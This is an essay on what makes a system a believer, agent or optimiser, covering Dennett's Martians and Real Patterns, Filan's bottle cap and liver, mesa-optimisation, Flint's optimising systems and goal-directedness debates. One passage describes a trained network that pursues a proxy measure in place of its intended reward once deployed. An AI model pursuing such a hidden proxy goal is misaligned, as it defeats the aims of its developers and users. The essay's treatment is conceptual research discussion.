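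In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks how much computation an interpretation requires. Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess. They have a code that turns any chess position, not just those from a single game, into an arrangement of water at the top and turns the arrangement at the bottom into a move. Water doesn't fall according to the rules of chess, so whoever constructs the code has to work out the good moves and build them in. Aaronson suggests comparing the best chess program that consults the waterfall with the best one that doesn't. He conjectures that the program without the waterfall would play equally well with about the same time and memory, in which case the waterfall contributes nothing. A chess computer does contribute, because it is easy to type in a position and read off the move, and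 without the computer somebody would have to work out the move.

This gives Christiano's rule of thumb a more exact form. Ascribing beliefs to a system is unreasonable if the interpreter could get the same beliefs without the system with about as little effort. Ascribing knowledge of prime numbers to the file converter fails this test immediately. Ascribing beliefs to quicksort passes when it sorts a million names, but not when it sorts 5 and 6, because an interpreter can compare those two numbers while reading the output. A thermostat computes almost nothing, but it supplies a measurement that an interpreter would otherwise need a thermometer to get.

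The rule does not determine what the coin machine's state is about in Panama. We can translate the state as "a US quarter is here" or just as easily as "a quarter-balboa is here", and in both cases the machine has tested the coin.

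## Martians who predict people without attributing beliefs

An engineer can describe a coin machine without attributing beliefs to it because its workings are easy to follow, but nobody can follow a human brain that way. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to clever engineers. The Martians know where every particle is and can calculate where it will go. They can predict the Dow Jones index's closing figure days in advance, though they see only particles where we see brokers and bids.

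The Martians treat people the way Cleo thinks an engineer with the source code can treat a robot. If people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view, then whether someone has beliefs seems to depend on how clever the observer is.

### An order for 500 shares

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker decide to order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. He could have dialled with a different finger or used different words, or a colleague could have made the call, and the market would have carried on in the same way. If the Martians don't see that there are indefinitely many ways to place that order, they have missed a real fact about the market, just as someone who doesn't realise that many different devices can serve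 as a spark plug hasn't understood the engine.

He then imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian, who both hear Mrs. Gardner's side of a telephone call. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and Mrs. Gardner asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same thing, but first has to calculate a huge number of events, such as the car slowing down at a crossing five miles away to avoid hitting another vehicle. The Earthling knows nothing about the crossing, so the correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian.

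This story has a flaw, as he admits. A Martian who bets with an Earthling already treats the Earthling as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. To avoid this, he suggests disguising the Earthling as a Martian. He adds that the Martians must at least have the concept of belief, since they observe, theorise and communicate, and so must think of themselves as having beliefs. A member of his audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could also calculate the Earthling's prediction from physics, and so wouldn't be surprised by it. He agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that this mechanism had produced a true sentence about the car with so little information.

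The contest adds to the example of the shares by showing that the Earthling needs less information as well as less calculation. This is possible only because the car's arrival doesn't depend on most of the details. The driver will slow down for another vehicle, or go round a closed road, and still come home with the wine. This is a fact about the driver that doesn't depend on how much computing power the observer has.

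A patient Martian could discover this fact by repeating the calculation with a closed road, or with different finger movements for the stockbroker. So the Martian can predict any single case, real or imagined, but has no account of what the cases have in common. Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, tells a fable about this kind of gap. Box A has two buttons, and pressing either one sends a long string of digits down a wire to box B. One button always makes a red light flash on box B, and the other always makes a green light flash. Scientists find an ordinary computer in each box and can work out from the programs which light any given string will produce, but they can't find anything that the "red" strings have in common.

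The computer in each box stores a large collection of facts about the world, written in a different language from the other's. One button makes box A send a true sentence, and the other makes it send a false one. Box B translates the sentence and checks it against its own facts. The scientists knew every step in both programs, but they couldn't explain why the button pressed on box A always matched the light on box B until they thought of the strings as true or false.

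### When a pattern is real

People can also see patterns that aren't there, so we need a way to tell whether the Earthling has found a real one. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes a test based on the length of descriptions. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, his program alternated ten black dots with ten white dots, starting with black, which makes five black squares. It also added random noise. The notes on the version reprinted by Bedau and Humphreys give the noise in frames A to F as 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent.

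Someone who wants to send an exact copy of a frame can list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. This list is called the *bit map*. Or they can send a message such as "ten black, ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88, ...". The mathematician Gregory Chaitin calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett adopts this idea and says that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description.

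How much shorter the message is depends on the noise and on how we list the exceptions. If p is the chance that noise changes a dot, information theory gives the average length of the best possible list as 900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits. A simpler method is to list the position of each changed dot, which takes about 10 bits per exception.

| Frame | Noise | Average number of exceptions | Bits to give each position | Bits with the best list |
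|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

We also have to add the bits that describe the squares. With the simpler method, only frame D has a description shorter than 900 bits, even though anyone can see the squares in frame B. The best list saves more than half the bits for frame B but at most 77 for frame E, so the pattern in E is barely real. Frame F has no such pattern, although the same program printed it.

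Real image files behave the same way. The website Geometry Matters reproduces a test by Tyler Millhouse, who compressed six checkerboard images, each noisier than the last. Every file was 65 KB before compression, and the compressed sizes were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

A sender can't shorten every message by giving each frame a short name, such as "A", because the receiver would need a system that names every possible frame of 900 dots, and some of those names would have to be 900 bits long.

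We often don't need an exact copy. Someone who only cares about the general look of frame A can say "black squares with 25% noise", which also describes frame C. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* makes the related point that randomness is easy to compress if the aim is to reproduce the statistics of a signal. For example, you can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. The Earthling can also leave out details, since "he will order 500 shares" doesn't specify which finger he will use.

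### A chess player made of dots

People can be in the Martians' position when they watch the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, each cell follows one rule, which depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and with any other number it is off. Every cell is visible, so anyone who applies the rule carefully can predict the whole grid perfectly.

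Players soon start talking about shapes as well as cells. A *glider* is a shape made of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and an *eater* is a shape that can destroy a glider in four ticks. In principle, players could use such shapes to build a computer that can run any program, including a chess program. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

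Suppose such a computer is playing chess against itself. Someone who knows only the rule can predict the next move by calculating the states of a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand ticks. Someone who recognises that the computer is playing chess can instead work out White's best move and predict that. This takes far less work but is riskier, because the program may play badly or a stray glider may break the machine.

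This is a problem for Ben's claim that people can simply read off what a machine believes. Someone may know the rule and the state of every cell without suspecting that there is a chess player on the screen. They would have to think to look for one, then work out which cells represent which pieces.

The torch robot does less well on this test. "It believes the cellar is dark and wants to have a torch when it is dark" is no shorter than "it holds the torch until a click, then hangs it up until the next one". The description of the mechanism already captures the pattern in what the robot does.

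### Whether beliefs exist or only save work

A critic may say that all this shows only that the concept of belief saves work, which the Martians have no need to do. One of Dennett's examples seems to support the critic. We could treat a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett doesn't count the lectern as a believer, because attributing beliefs to it gives us no power to predict it that we didn't already have. But attributing beliefs to people gives the Martians no new power to predict them either, so by this standard people wouldn't count as believers for the Martians.

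jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, accepts something close to this. In his reading of the thought experiment, it is fair to say that people wouldn't really be believers to the Martians, and a system stops looking like an agent once someone understands its mechanism perfectly. Dennett explicitly discourages this reading. He says that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that it is an objective fact how well the stance would work if they did.

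The test in *Real Patterns* gives Dennett a better reason to deny that the lectern has beliefs. "It stays where it is" is already a short description, and adding beliefs makes it longer for everybody. Beliefs would shorten a description of the stockbroker, even for a Martian who is happy with the long version. So the critic is right that the concept of belief saves work, but wrong to conclude that the saving exists only for someone who needs it.

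Whether this is enough for beliefs to exist depends on what we mean by "exist". Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points. He also defines his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. It is just as well defined, but nobody has any use for it. He suggests that we call centres of gravity real because they help us describe real forces, and he thinks we can call beliefs real for a similar reason. If we use "real" in this way, there is no further question about whether beliefs exist or merely make people easier to predict.

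Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also comes from a matching pattern in the brain. Dennett answered with another set of frames, in which he scattered black dots thickly around five positions in each row, so that the dark areas faded gradually into the light ones. Then he repeatedly picked a small group of neighbouring dots at random and gave them all the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp black bars appeared, much like the ones in the first set, although the process included no "ten black, ten white" rule. Dennett thought that some version of Fodor's theory would probably turn out to be true, but denied that success in predicting people proves it.

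In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy suggested that the defence of belief was "overly pragmatist" and needed more analysis of how matter represents beliefs. He thought most of this analysis would be compatible with the ancient Greek view that people think with their livers, so he was not asking for neurophysiology. He also warned against requiring the concept of belief to apply in every possible state of the world, and held that it has meaning only within approximate theories. If so, belief's absence from the Martians' exact physics is no objection to the concept.

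One difficulty with identifying beliefs with patterns is that the same data may contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagines two men, Jones and Brown, who bet on what a woman called Ella will do, each using a different account of her beliefs and desires. Both accounts are compact, both men win far more often than they would by chance, and each treats his failures as noise. On one occasion Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones may do better on other occasions, and their records may be equally good overall. Dennett accepts that in such a case there would be no further fact about which account gives her real beliefs.

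The thought experiment gives good reason to think that describing people only as particles would leave out something true. To conclude that people have beliefs, we also need the premise that having beliefs is a matter of fitting the kind of pattern the Martians miss. Dennett says that this is all there is to being a true believer, but Searle and Fodor would reject the premise, and the thought experiment gives them no new reason to accept it.

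### Agency as a name for ignorance

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from cases like the Martians'. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, an essay on an internet forum, suggests that agency is often a sign that an observer can't explain or predict what something does. A user may feel that a misbehaving program has a mind of its own, while the programmer sees bugs. Characters in a computer game seem less like agents as a player learns to predict them. The essay says that people would be automatons to a being that could predict them perfectly.

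A commenter took a similar view in a discussion of what makes something an optimiser, meaning a system that steers towards outcomes that score well by some measure. The commenter's example was a pot of boiling water, in which bubbles are born, travel towards lower pressure, grow, split, sometimes merge and die at the surface. Described this way, from the outside, they sound much like bacteria. But nobody minds turning off the stove, and the commenter thought this was because we know how bubbles work and can make more whenever we like. The commenter concluded that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who see mechanisms as human.

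Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher whose post about a bottle cap and a liver had started the discussion, replied that he could understand and build something that runs the UCB algorithm and would still call it an optimisation algorithm. UCB ("upper confidence bound") is a procedure for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown average payoffs, such as slot machines. At each turn, it adds a bonus to each option's average payoff so far, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total.

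Anyone with the record of past payoffs can calculate UCB's next choice on paper, so ignorance of what it will do can't be Filan's reason for calling it an optimiser. The commenter, who admitted not knowing the algorithm well, replied that UCB seemed to be something an agent follows, rather than a physical system with no agent in it, such as a chess bot. But Filan was talking about a system that runs the algorithm, which could be a small computer with no person inside it.

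In a comment on the essay on bugs, a programmer gave a similar example, a simulated robot he had written that finds and eats virtual food. He knew exactly how it worked and still thought it had agency, though much less than a person. Another commenter expected AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to seem intelligent even to its own programmers when they played against it.

These examples show that people don't always stop calling something an agent when they understand its mechanism, though a supporter of the ignorance view could say that they ought to. The view also has trouble with things that nobody can predict. One commenter pointed out that coin tosses don't seem like agents. The essay's author gave the partial answer that people can at least predict that a coin will behave randomly, and that agency appears when they can't make any useful prediction. But people who see a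 strong chess player as an agent usually do so because they can predict something useful, such as who will win.

The ignorance view is more convincing as an account of how people *come to suspect* that something is an agent. Someone who runs from a tornado and keeps finding it in front of them may well feel that it is hunting them. They give up this idea when they learn more about the weather, because it was a bad explanation. Similarly, saying that bubbles "want to get to the surface" adds nothing to saying that they are lighter than water, so by the test of short descriptions they had little agency even before anyone understood why they rise. Learning how a chess program works, however, doesn't make its moves any easier to summarise without mentioning that it is trying to win.

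### Predicting the result but not the moves

Abram Demski gives the observer's ignorance a more precise role in *Vingean Agency*. He named this kind of agency after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who discussed how hard it is to predict beings more intelligent than oneself. A system has Vingean agency for an observer who can predict the result the system will bring about but not the actions it will take to get there. For example, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing but can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would play equally well.

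If the beginner gets a computer that can work out all the grandmaster's moves, the grandmaster's Vingean agency is gone. Demski says that it "disappears when we look at it too closely". The Martians would find no Vingean agency in people.

A commenter asked why it should be a problem that Martians could predict people without attributing beliefs, since any abstraction can be bypassed in the same way. Someone who has never seen a helium balloon can predict that it will rise by comparing the densities of the gases. With enough computing power, they could make the same prediction from the individual molecules, without the idea of density.

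The comparison with density is helpful, but Vingean agency, unlike density, is partly a fact about the observer, so it disappears when the observer learns to compute the moves. The balloon is still less dense than the air when nobody needs to know it. The other half of the definition remains true even when the observer can compute the moves. The grandmaster would still beat the beginner from almost any ordinary position, whatever the beginner tried, and someone with a list of all the moves could check this. UCB satisfies only this half. We can calculate each of its choices, and we can also predict, without calculating any of them, that in the long run it will almost always choose the best slot machine.

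So someone who knows a system's algorithm may find no Vingean agency in it and still find that it reliably reaches the same result by many different routes. The Martians overlooked this pattern in the driver with the bottle of wine. Whether to call the pattern "agency" is a question of definition.

### Whether the pattern will hold in new situations

A successful pattern may also fail when circumstances change. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this point in a comment on jbkjr's essay, though he agreed that the intentional stance explains what people mean by agency. People who argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction are making a claim about situations nobody has observed, and they often say the system will behave dangerously because it will be an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system well, Shah asked, why should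 it keep doing so in those situations? He thought the answer had to come from elsewhere, such as details of the mechanism, trends in earlier systems, or knowledge of the kinds of solutions training tends to produce.

The torch robot can illustrate his question. Suppose the tally program runs on a robot whose counter has four digits and sticks at 9999. For the first 9,999 clicks, we can predict this robot, or one running the flip program, by saying that it knows whether the lamp is lit and wants a torch in the dark. At the next click the lamp goes out. The flip robot picks up its torch, but the tally robot leaves its torch on the hook and never touches it again. We could not have predicted this failure from the 9,999 successes, but we could have predicted it by reading the program.

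jbkjr replied that we can require a description in terms of beliefs and goals to work in new situations as well as in the ones we have seen. To build such a description, we would want it to match the actual causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, so we would have to make assumptions about how the system works inside. But he regarded these as additional assumptions, needed to explain why the stance will keep working. They don't replace the stance as an account of what an agent is. Shah agreed with all of this.

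So an engineer can say without looking at the counter that both robots have kept track of the lamp so far, but has to look at the counter to say how long that will last.

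## Bottle caps and livers

Looking inside a program only helps someone who knows what to look for. Daniel Filan, who would still call UCB an optimiser even if he had built it himself, wanted a definition of "optimiser" that people could apply to source code. He worried that programmers might build an optimiser without realising it. Suppose they train a neural network to control a robot, adjusting it to earn more reward. The trained network might itself pick actions by how well they score on some other measure that happened to go along with reward during training. Once the robot is in use, high scores on that measure may no longer go along with high reward, and the network may pursue the measure instead of the reward. Filan wanted the programmers to be able to find this out without running the network.

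Under one common kind of definition, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Filan includes Yudkowsky's definition of optimisation in this group and gives two counterexamples to it.

Abram Demski suggested the first, a bottle cap. Without the cap, the water in the bottle would evaporate or spill, so by this definition the cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in. He admits that Yudkowsky can avoid this example, because it is simpler to describe the cap as a rigid object than as an optimiser. But Filan is uneasy about that reply, because he thinks a system should still count as an optimiser even if it falls short of its objective in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code.

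Filan's other example is his own liver, which nobody can describe simply. If it failed, he would die and stop earning money. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. His liver therefore optimises his bank balance under the definition. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

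He also rejects defining an optimiser as a system whose behaviour we can predict by assuming that it does nearly as well as possible at something, but can't usefully predict mechanically. Anyone with the source code can compute the behaviour mechanically, so under this definition the system would stop being an optimiser for the people who need to check it. This is the same problem as with the Martians who predict people without attributing beliefs to them. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes a real case of it, in which people stop calling a technique AI once they understand how it works.

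One reader of Filan's post suggested that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two options that affect it, and choose between them in a way that tends to raise the quantity being optimised. This excludes the bottle cap, which senses nothing and has no options. It also excludes the liver as an optimiser of its owner's bank account, because the liver senses the blood but not the bank account. Another reader pointed out that the liver affects the bank account only by affecting its owner's health, so we should call it a health optimiser. But it affects health only through particular chemicals, and we need some reason to stop before we reach a full list of its physical effects. The reader suggested stopping at whichever description is simplest in our own vocabulary. The liver would then be a health optimiser to most people and a detoxifier to a doctor, so the definition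 would depend on the observer.

Filan wanted something more objective. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he still thought of agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works, but knew of no definition that captured this fact and avoided his counterexamples. So he agrees with Ada that the algorithm settles the question and that people need a definition to work out the answer from it.

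### Looking for a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The bottle cap fails this test because it doesn't search, although its designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in. A liver also seems to fail, since it doesn't compare ways of treating the blood and score them by their effect on its owner's savings.

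With this definition, we can distinguish two kinds of objective. A system's *behavioural objective* is the one it appears to pursue. Even a bottle cap has one, because we can give it a score of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, but knowing this is useless. A *mesa-objective* is the objective a trained optimiser uses in its search. Suppose a network learns to find the door in mazes where all the doors are red. It may be searching for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in those mazes fits both. Someone who could find the objective inside the network would know whether it will go to the door or the chair in a maze with a blue door and a red chair.

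But a program can also plan without searching. Imagine a cart on an empty warehouse floor marked out in squares. It has to reach a shelf five squares east and three squares north, and we could give it either of these programs:

- The *search program* tries sequences of moves, shorter ones first and in alphabetical order within each length. It predicts where each sequence would take the cart and stops at the first one that reaches the shelf. There are 65,536 sequences of eight moves, and 56 of them work. The first of those is five moves east and then three north.
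- The *subtraction program* subtracts the cart's coordinates from the shelf's and lists the moves it needs in alphabetical order, which also gives five moves east and then three north.

The two programs produce the same plan for every shelf on the floor, but according to Hubinger and colleagues, only the search program is an optimiser. The subtraction program also stores the shelf's position, works out a complete plan for getting there and makes a new plan when somebody moves the shelf. It doesn't search, because arithmetic gives it the answer directly. If we want to know whether the cart's program is aiming at the shelf, it seems odd for the answer to depend on whether the programmer noticed a shortcut.

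The definition is more useful when the floor isn't empty. Suppose someone leaves a pallet in the way, and we add it to the map that the search program uses for its predictions. The search program will find a way round the pallet, while the subtraction program will send the cart into it. So finding a search inside a system is good evidence that the system will cope with new obstacles, even if having a goal doesn't consist in searching.

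Searching may not be enough for having a goal either. A spreadsheet function that finds the lowest price in a column goes through the possible outputs and compares them by an explicit measure, but hardly anyone would say that the spreadsheet wants low prices. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches has enough structure for us to expect coherent objectives, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

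### Returning to a target

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, proposes that we look at the whole physical system instead of asking which object is the optimiser. An *optimising system* tends to move from any configuration in a large set, called its basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a computer that calculates the square root of 2 by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts with a guess of x = 1 and repeatedly replaces x with

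x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2),

so its second guess is 1.004. If somebody interrupts the program and changes x to 3, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses keep falling towards 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important variable like this. The basin has limits, though. Flint treats every number the computer can store as a possible starting point, but a guess of −1 leads to the negative square root, and a guess of 100 leads to numbers that get further and further from the answer.

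A building site is also an optimising system. If somebody knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

The bottle cap fails Flint's test because the water starts in the bottle and stays there. The target set is no smaller than the basin, and a water molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back. Flint says the person and the economy together form an optimising system, since a person who wants money will find ways round many obstacles to earning it. The liver is a necessary part of that system, but he thinks asking whether it does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

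This avoids saying that livers pursue money, but Filan also wanted to be able to ask about a part, such as the network that controls a robot. Two ideas in Flint's essay help with this. The first is that some systems divide fairly cleanly into something that acts and something it acts on, such as a robot and the vase it is moving, while others, such as a growing tree, don't. The second is *retargetability*, which means that a tiny change can give the system a different target. We can redirect the robot by altering a few memory cells, but we would have to alter the DNA in all of a tree's cells at once to change the shape of its leaves. Both cart programs are retargetable, because we can send the cart elsewhere by overwriting the shelf's coordinates, so this test detects something they have in common that the search test missed. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*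 also proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal or only looks as if it does.

A thermostat together with its furnace and room is an optimising system. If someone opens a window for a while on a cold day, the room returns to the set temperature afterwards. The torch robot is less robust. If its microphone misses a single click, it holds the torch at the wrong times from then on, because nothing in its program corrects the error.

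A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that his definition is just the definition of an attractor, a standard idea in the mathematics of changing systems. The reviewer argued that mentioning disturbances adds nothing, because a system that is still in the attractor's basin will reach the target anyway. The reviewer also thought that agency requires learning, so that an agent can steer many different worlds towards a result without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without this requirement, we would have to group AI risk with pandemics and runaway global warming, since bacteria and a warming climate also move towards certain outcomes.

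This is a fair objection if Flint's definition is meant to cover agents, but he says a tree is an optimising system and not a goal-directed agent. He sees optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley optimises weakly, and it optimises more strongly if a robot will lift it over any barrier. One of Filan's readers similarly compared an ordinary bottle cap with a superintelligent one that has mechanical arms and fights to stay on its bottle. The ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances. Another reader asked how anyone would count circumstances, since a boulder does better than a person in many of them. Neither Flint nor the first reader has a general answer.

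### Whether goals are a matter of behaviour

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, argued that a definition of goal-directedness shouldn't mention a system's inner workings. People in his field want to know whether less goal-directed systems would be safer, and whether they could compete with more goal-directed ones. Safety and competitiveness depend only on what a system does, so Shimi concluded that goal-directedness should too. Otherwise, two systems could behave identically, and so be equally safe, while one was more goal-directed than the other. On his view, even a giant lookup table is as goal-directed as any other program with the same policy. Source code still matters in practice, because it may be all we have for predicting what a system will do.

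John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, replied that this doesn't follow. His argument used abstract properties, but we can illustrate it with parcels. Whether a parcel fits through a letterbox depends only on its size. Knowing which shop sent it may help us predict whether it will fit, because a jeweller's sells rings and another shop sells lamps. But that is no reason to define a jeweller's by the size of its parcels. Similarly, Wentworth thought that goal-directedness causes behaviour, and we don't have to define a cause by its effects.

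He also doubted that equally dangerous systems must be equally goal-directed. An AI system without a goal could still be dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are, by making big, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop them. He thought the main reason to study goal-directedness was to understand what humans want, so that people can build AI that does it. It is much less clear that human wants are only a matter of behaviour.

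Another commenter compared goals to anger. Knowing that a man is angry helps us predict whether he will punch us, but he might be pretending, or he might be angry but too tired to fight. Shimi answered that if the man would act exactly the same in every possible situation whether he was angry or pretending, the difference can't matter to someone who only wants to predict punches.

Shimi is right about this, because a complete policy includes every situation in which the pretence would show. But nobody can observe a complete policy. The commenter gave the example of AlphaGo, which looks ahead through possible games before it moves. One of its neural networks can play very well by itself without looking ahead. It would be hard to tell from a few games whether we were watching the full system or the network alone, but knowing would help us predict moves in positions we hadn't seen.

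Shimi accepted all of Wentworth's criticisms of his argument except the one about human wants, because his own questions were about AI. He said he still disagreed with the conclusion but had no decisive argument. He continued to think that two systems with the same behaviour must be equally goal-directed. Wentworth was open to a behavioural definition and had only denied that Shimi's argument supported one.

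In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi admitted that he might have seemed to say that nobody should use knowledge of a system's workings. He said people probably need it to *check* whether a system is goal-directed, because there may be no other practical way to predict the system's behaviour. But he still thought they should first work out which behaviours they expect from goal-directed systems, because even someone who prefers a structural definition has to choose a structure that produces those behaviours.

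Filan's liver example gives Shimi some support. The definition Filan attacked depends only on what would happen if the liver were absent or acted at random. A better behavioural definition could also include what the liver would do if its owner lost his job. The liver would carry on as before, whereas something trying to raise his bank balance would change what it did. So the example shows that one behavioural definition is too crude, but it doesn't show that a good definition has to be structural.

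### Behaving as one machine and working as another

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* keeps both senses of "goal-directed" and explains the difference using finite automata, which are simple machines that read a series of symbols and either accept or reject it. In a *deterministic* automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine a single next state. In a *nondeterministic* automaton, they may lead to several states, and the machine accepts the series if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic counterpart that accepts exactly the same series, so nobody can distinguish the two by their inputs and outputs.

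But the deterministic machine may need many more states. Suppose we want a machine that reads clicks and silences and accepts a series if the tenth symbol from the end is a click. A nondeterministic automaton needs only 11 states. When it reads a click, it can either stay in its starting state or treat that click as the tenth symbol from the end and count nine more. A deterministic automaton has only one possible move at each step, so it has to keep track of which of the last ten symbols were clicks. This takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states.

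The essay calls a machine *behaviourally* nondeterministic to the extent that its behaviour is simpler to describe as that of a nondeterministic automaton, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if it works like one inside. Our 1,024-state machine is behaviourally nondeterministic but mechanistically deterministic. The 11-state description is still shorter even for someone who has the machine's code, so the behavioural test, like Dennett's test of short descriptions, avoids Filan's objection.

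A commenter doubted that anyone could build a nondeterministic automaton, since real machines follow either fixed rules or probabilities. If that is right, some machines behave as nondeterministic automata but none works as one. The commenter also criticised the essay's example of a maze solver that might use either rules of thumb or a systematic search, because the two methods would behave the same way only in the mazes used for training and testing. The cart programs avoid this criticism because their plans agree for every shelf.

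The essay's main conjecture is that a system that behaves in a goal-directed way will also work in a goal-directed way, given certain assumptions, such as a complicated enough goal and varied enough surroundings. The warehouse example makes this plausible. Subtraction is enough on an empty floor, but it is hard to think of an equally simple shortcut that works for every arrangement of pallets.

Even if the conjecture is true, it may be hard to find the goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but it did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But anyone who has the weights and some examples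 of each task can run the network and see which examples it classifies well. The experiment shows that one way of reading the weights failed, but the weights could still determine which task the network learned.

### A condition every agent must meet

Even without an agreed definition of agency, we might be able to find something that every agent must have. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose such a condition in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They think behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency, partly because circumstances can hide a system's abilities, as when the best poker player loses through bad luck. They instead sort systems by how each one turns an input I into an output R, with some random noise ε.

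| Class | Equation | What the system can do | Some of their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t) | react, without memory | simple reflexes, ordinary resistors |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | use memory, but with a fixed rule T | electronic filters, memristors |
| III | R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, where T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t) | change its own rule in response to its past outputs | recurrent neural networks, biological neural networks |

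A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it. Kagan and colleagues simulated an ordinary memristor and one that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. When they applied a regular wave and plotted current against voltage, the ordinary memristor kept tracing the same loop, while the adaptive one's loop gradually shifted. They put the adaptive memristor in Class III. They hold that only systems in this class can be agents, but they don't claim that every system in it is one.

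If they are right, we can rule out thermostats. We can also rule out a chess program that works out each move from the current board alone, because its way of turning positions into moves never changes. Dennett would disagree, since he counts a good enough chess machine as a believer.

Their classification of thermostats is confusing. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but these are two names for the same kind of device. McCarthy's thermostat needs some memory for the middle of its range, so it can't belong in Class I. In their own thermostat simulation, a timer does the switching regardless of the input. Still, none of these problems puts thermostats in Class III.

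The line between Classes II and III is a bigger problem. The torch robot's flip program seems to belong in Class II, because it stores a single bit and updates it by a fixed rule. But we can also describe it as switching between two rules:

- *Rule E*: hold the torch if there is silence, and hang it up if there is a click.
- *Rule O*: leave the torch on the hook if there is silence, and take it if there is a click.

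The robot uses rule E when its last output was to hold the torch, and rule O when it was to leave the torch on the hook. Its rule therefore changes in response to its own output, as the equations for Class III require. Kagan and colleagues also require the system to transform its input irreversibly. A robot that reacts to coughs as well as clicks would meet this requirement too, because we couldn't tell from its arm which noise it had heard.

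We can also redescribe systems in the opposite direction. If we count the adaptive memristor's sensitivity as part of its memory, everything it does follows from one fixed set of equations. So a system's class seems to depend on which of its variables we call memory and which we call the rule. This is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who want agency to be an objective feature of the system and so reject the view that it depends on an observer's frame of reference.

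The condition excludes anything that always responds to the same input in the same way, and it gives us no reason to think a bottle cap might be an agent. It is less helpful with the liver, because a liver's response to a drink changes with past drinking. The livers of people who drink heavily make more of an enzyme that breaks down alcohol.

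## An object on a grid, described as an agent or as a device

Kagan and colleagues wanted agency to be an objective feature of a system, but someone still had to decide which of its variables were its memory and which were its rule. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) start from the observer. They hold that an observer can describe any physical system either as a *device*, which responds mechanically to its inputs, or as an *agent*, which pursues a goal. They then calculate how well each kind of description fits what the system has done.

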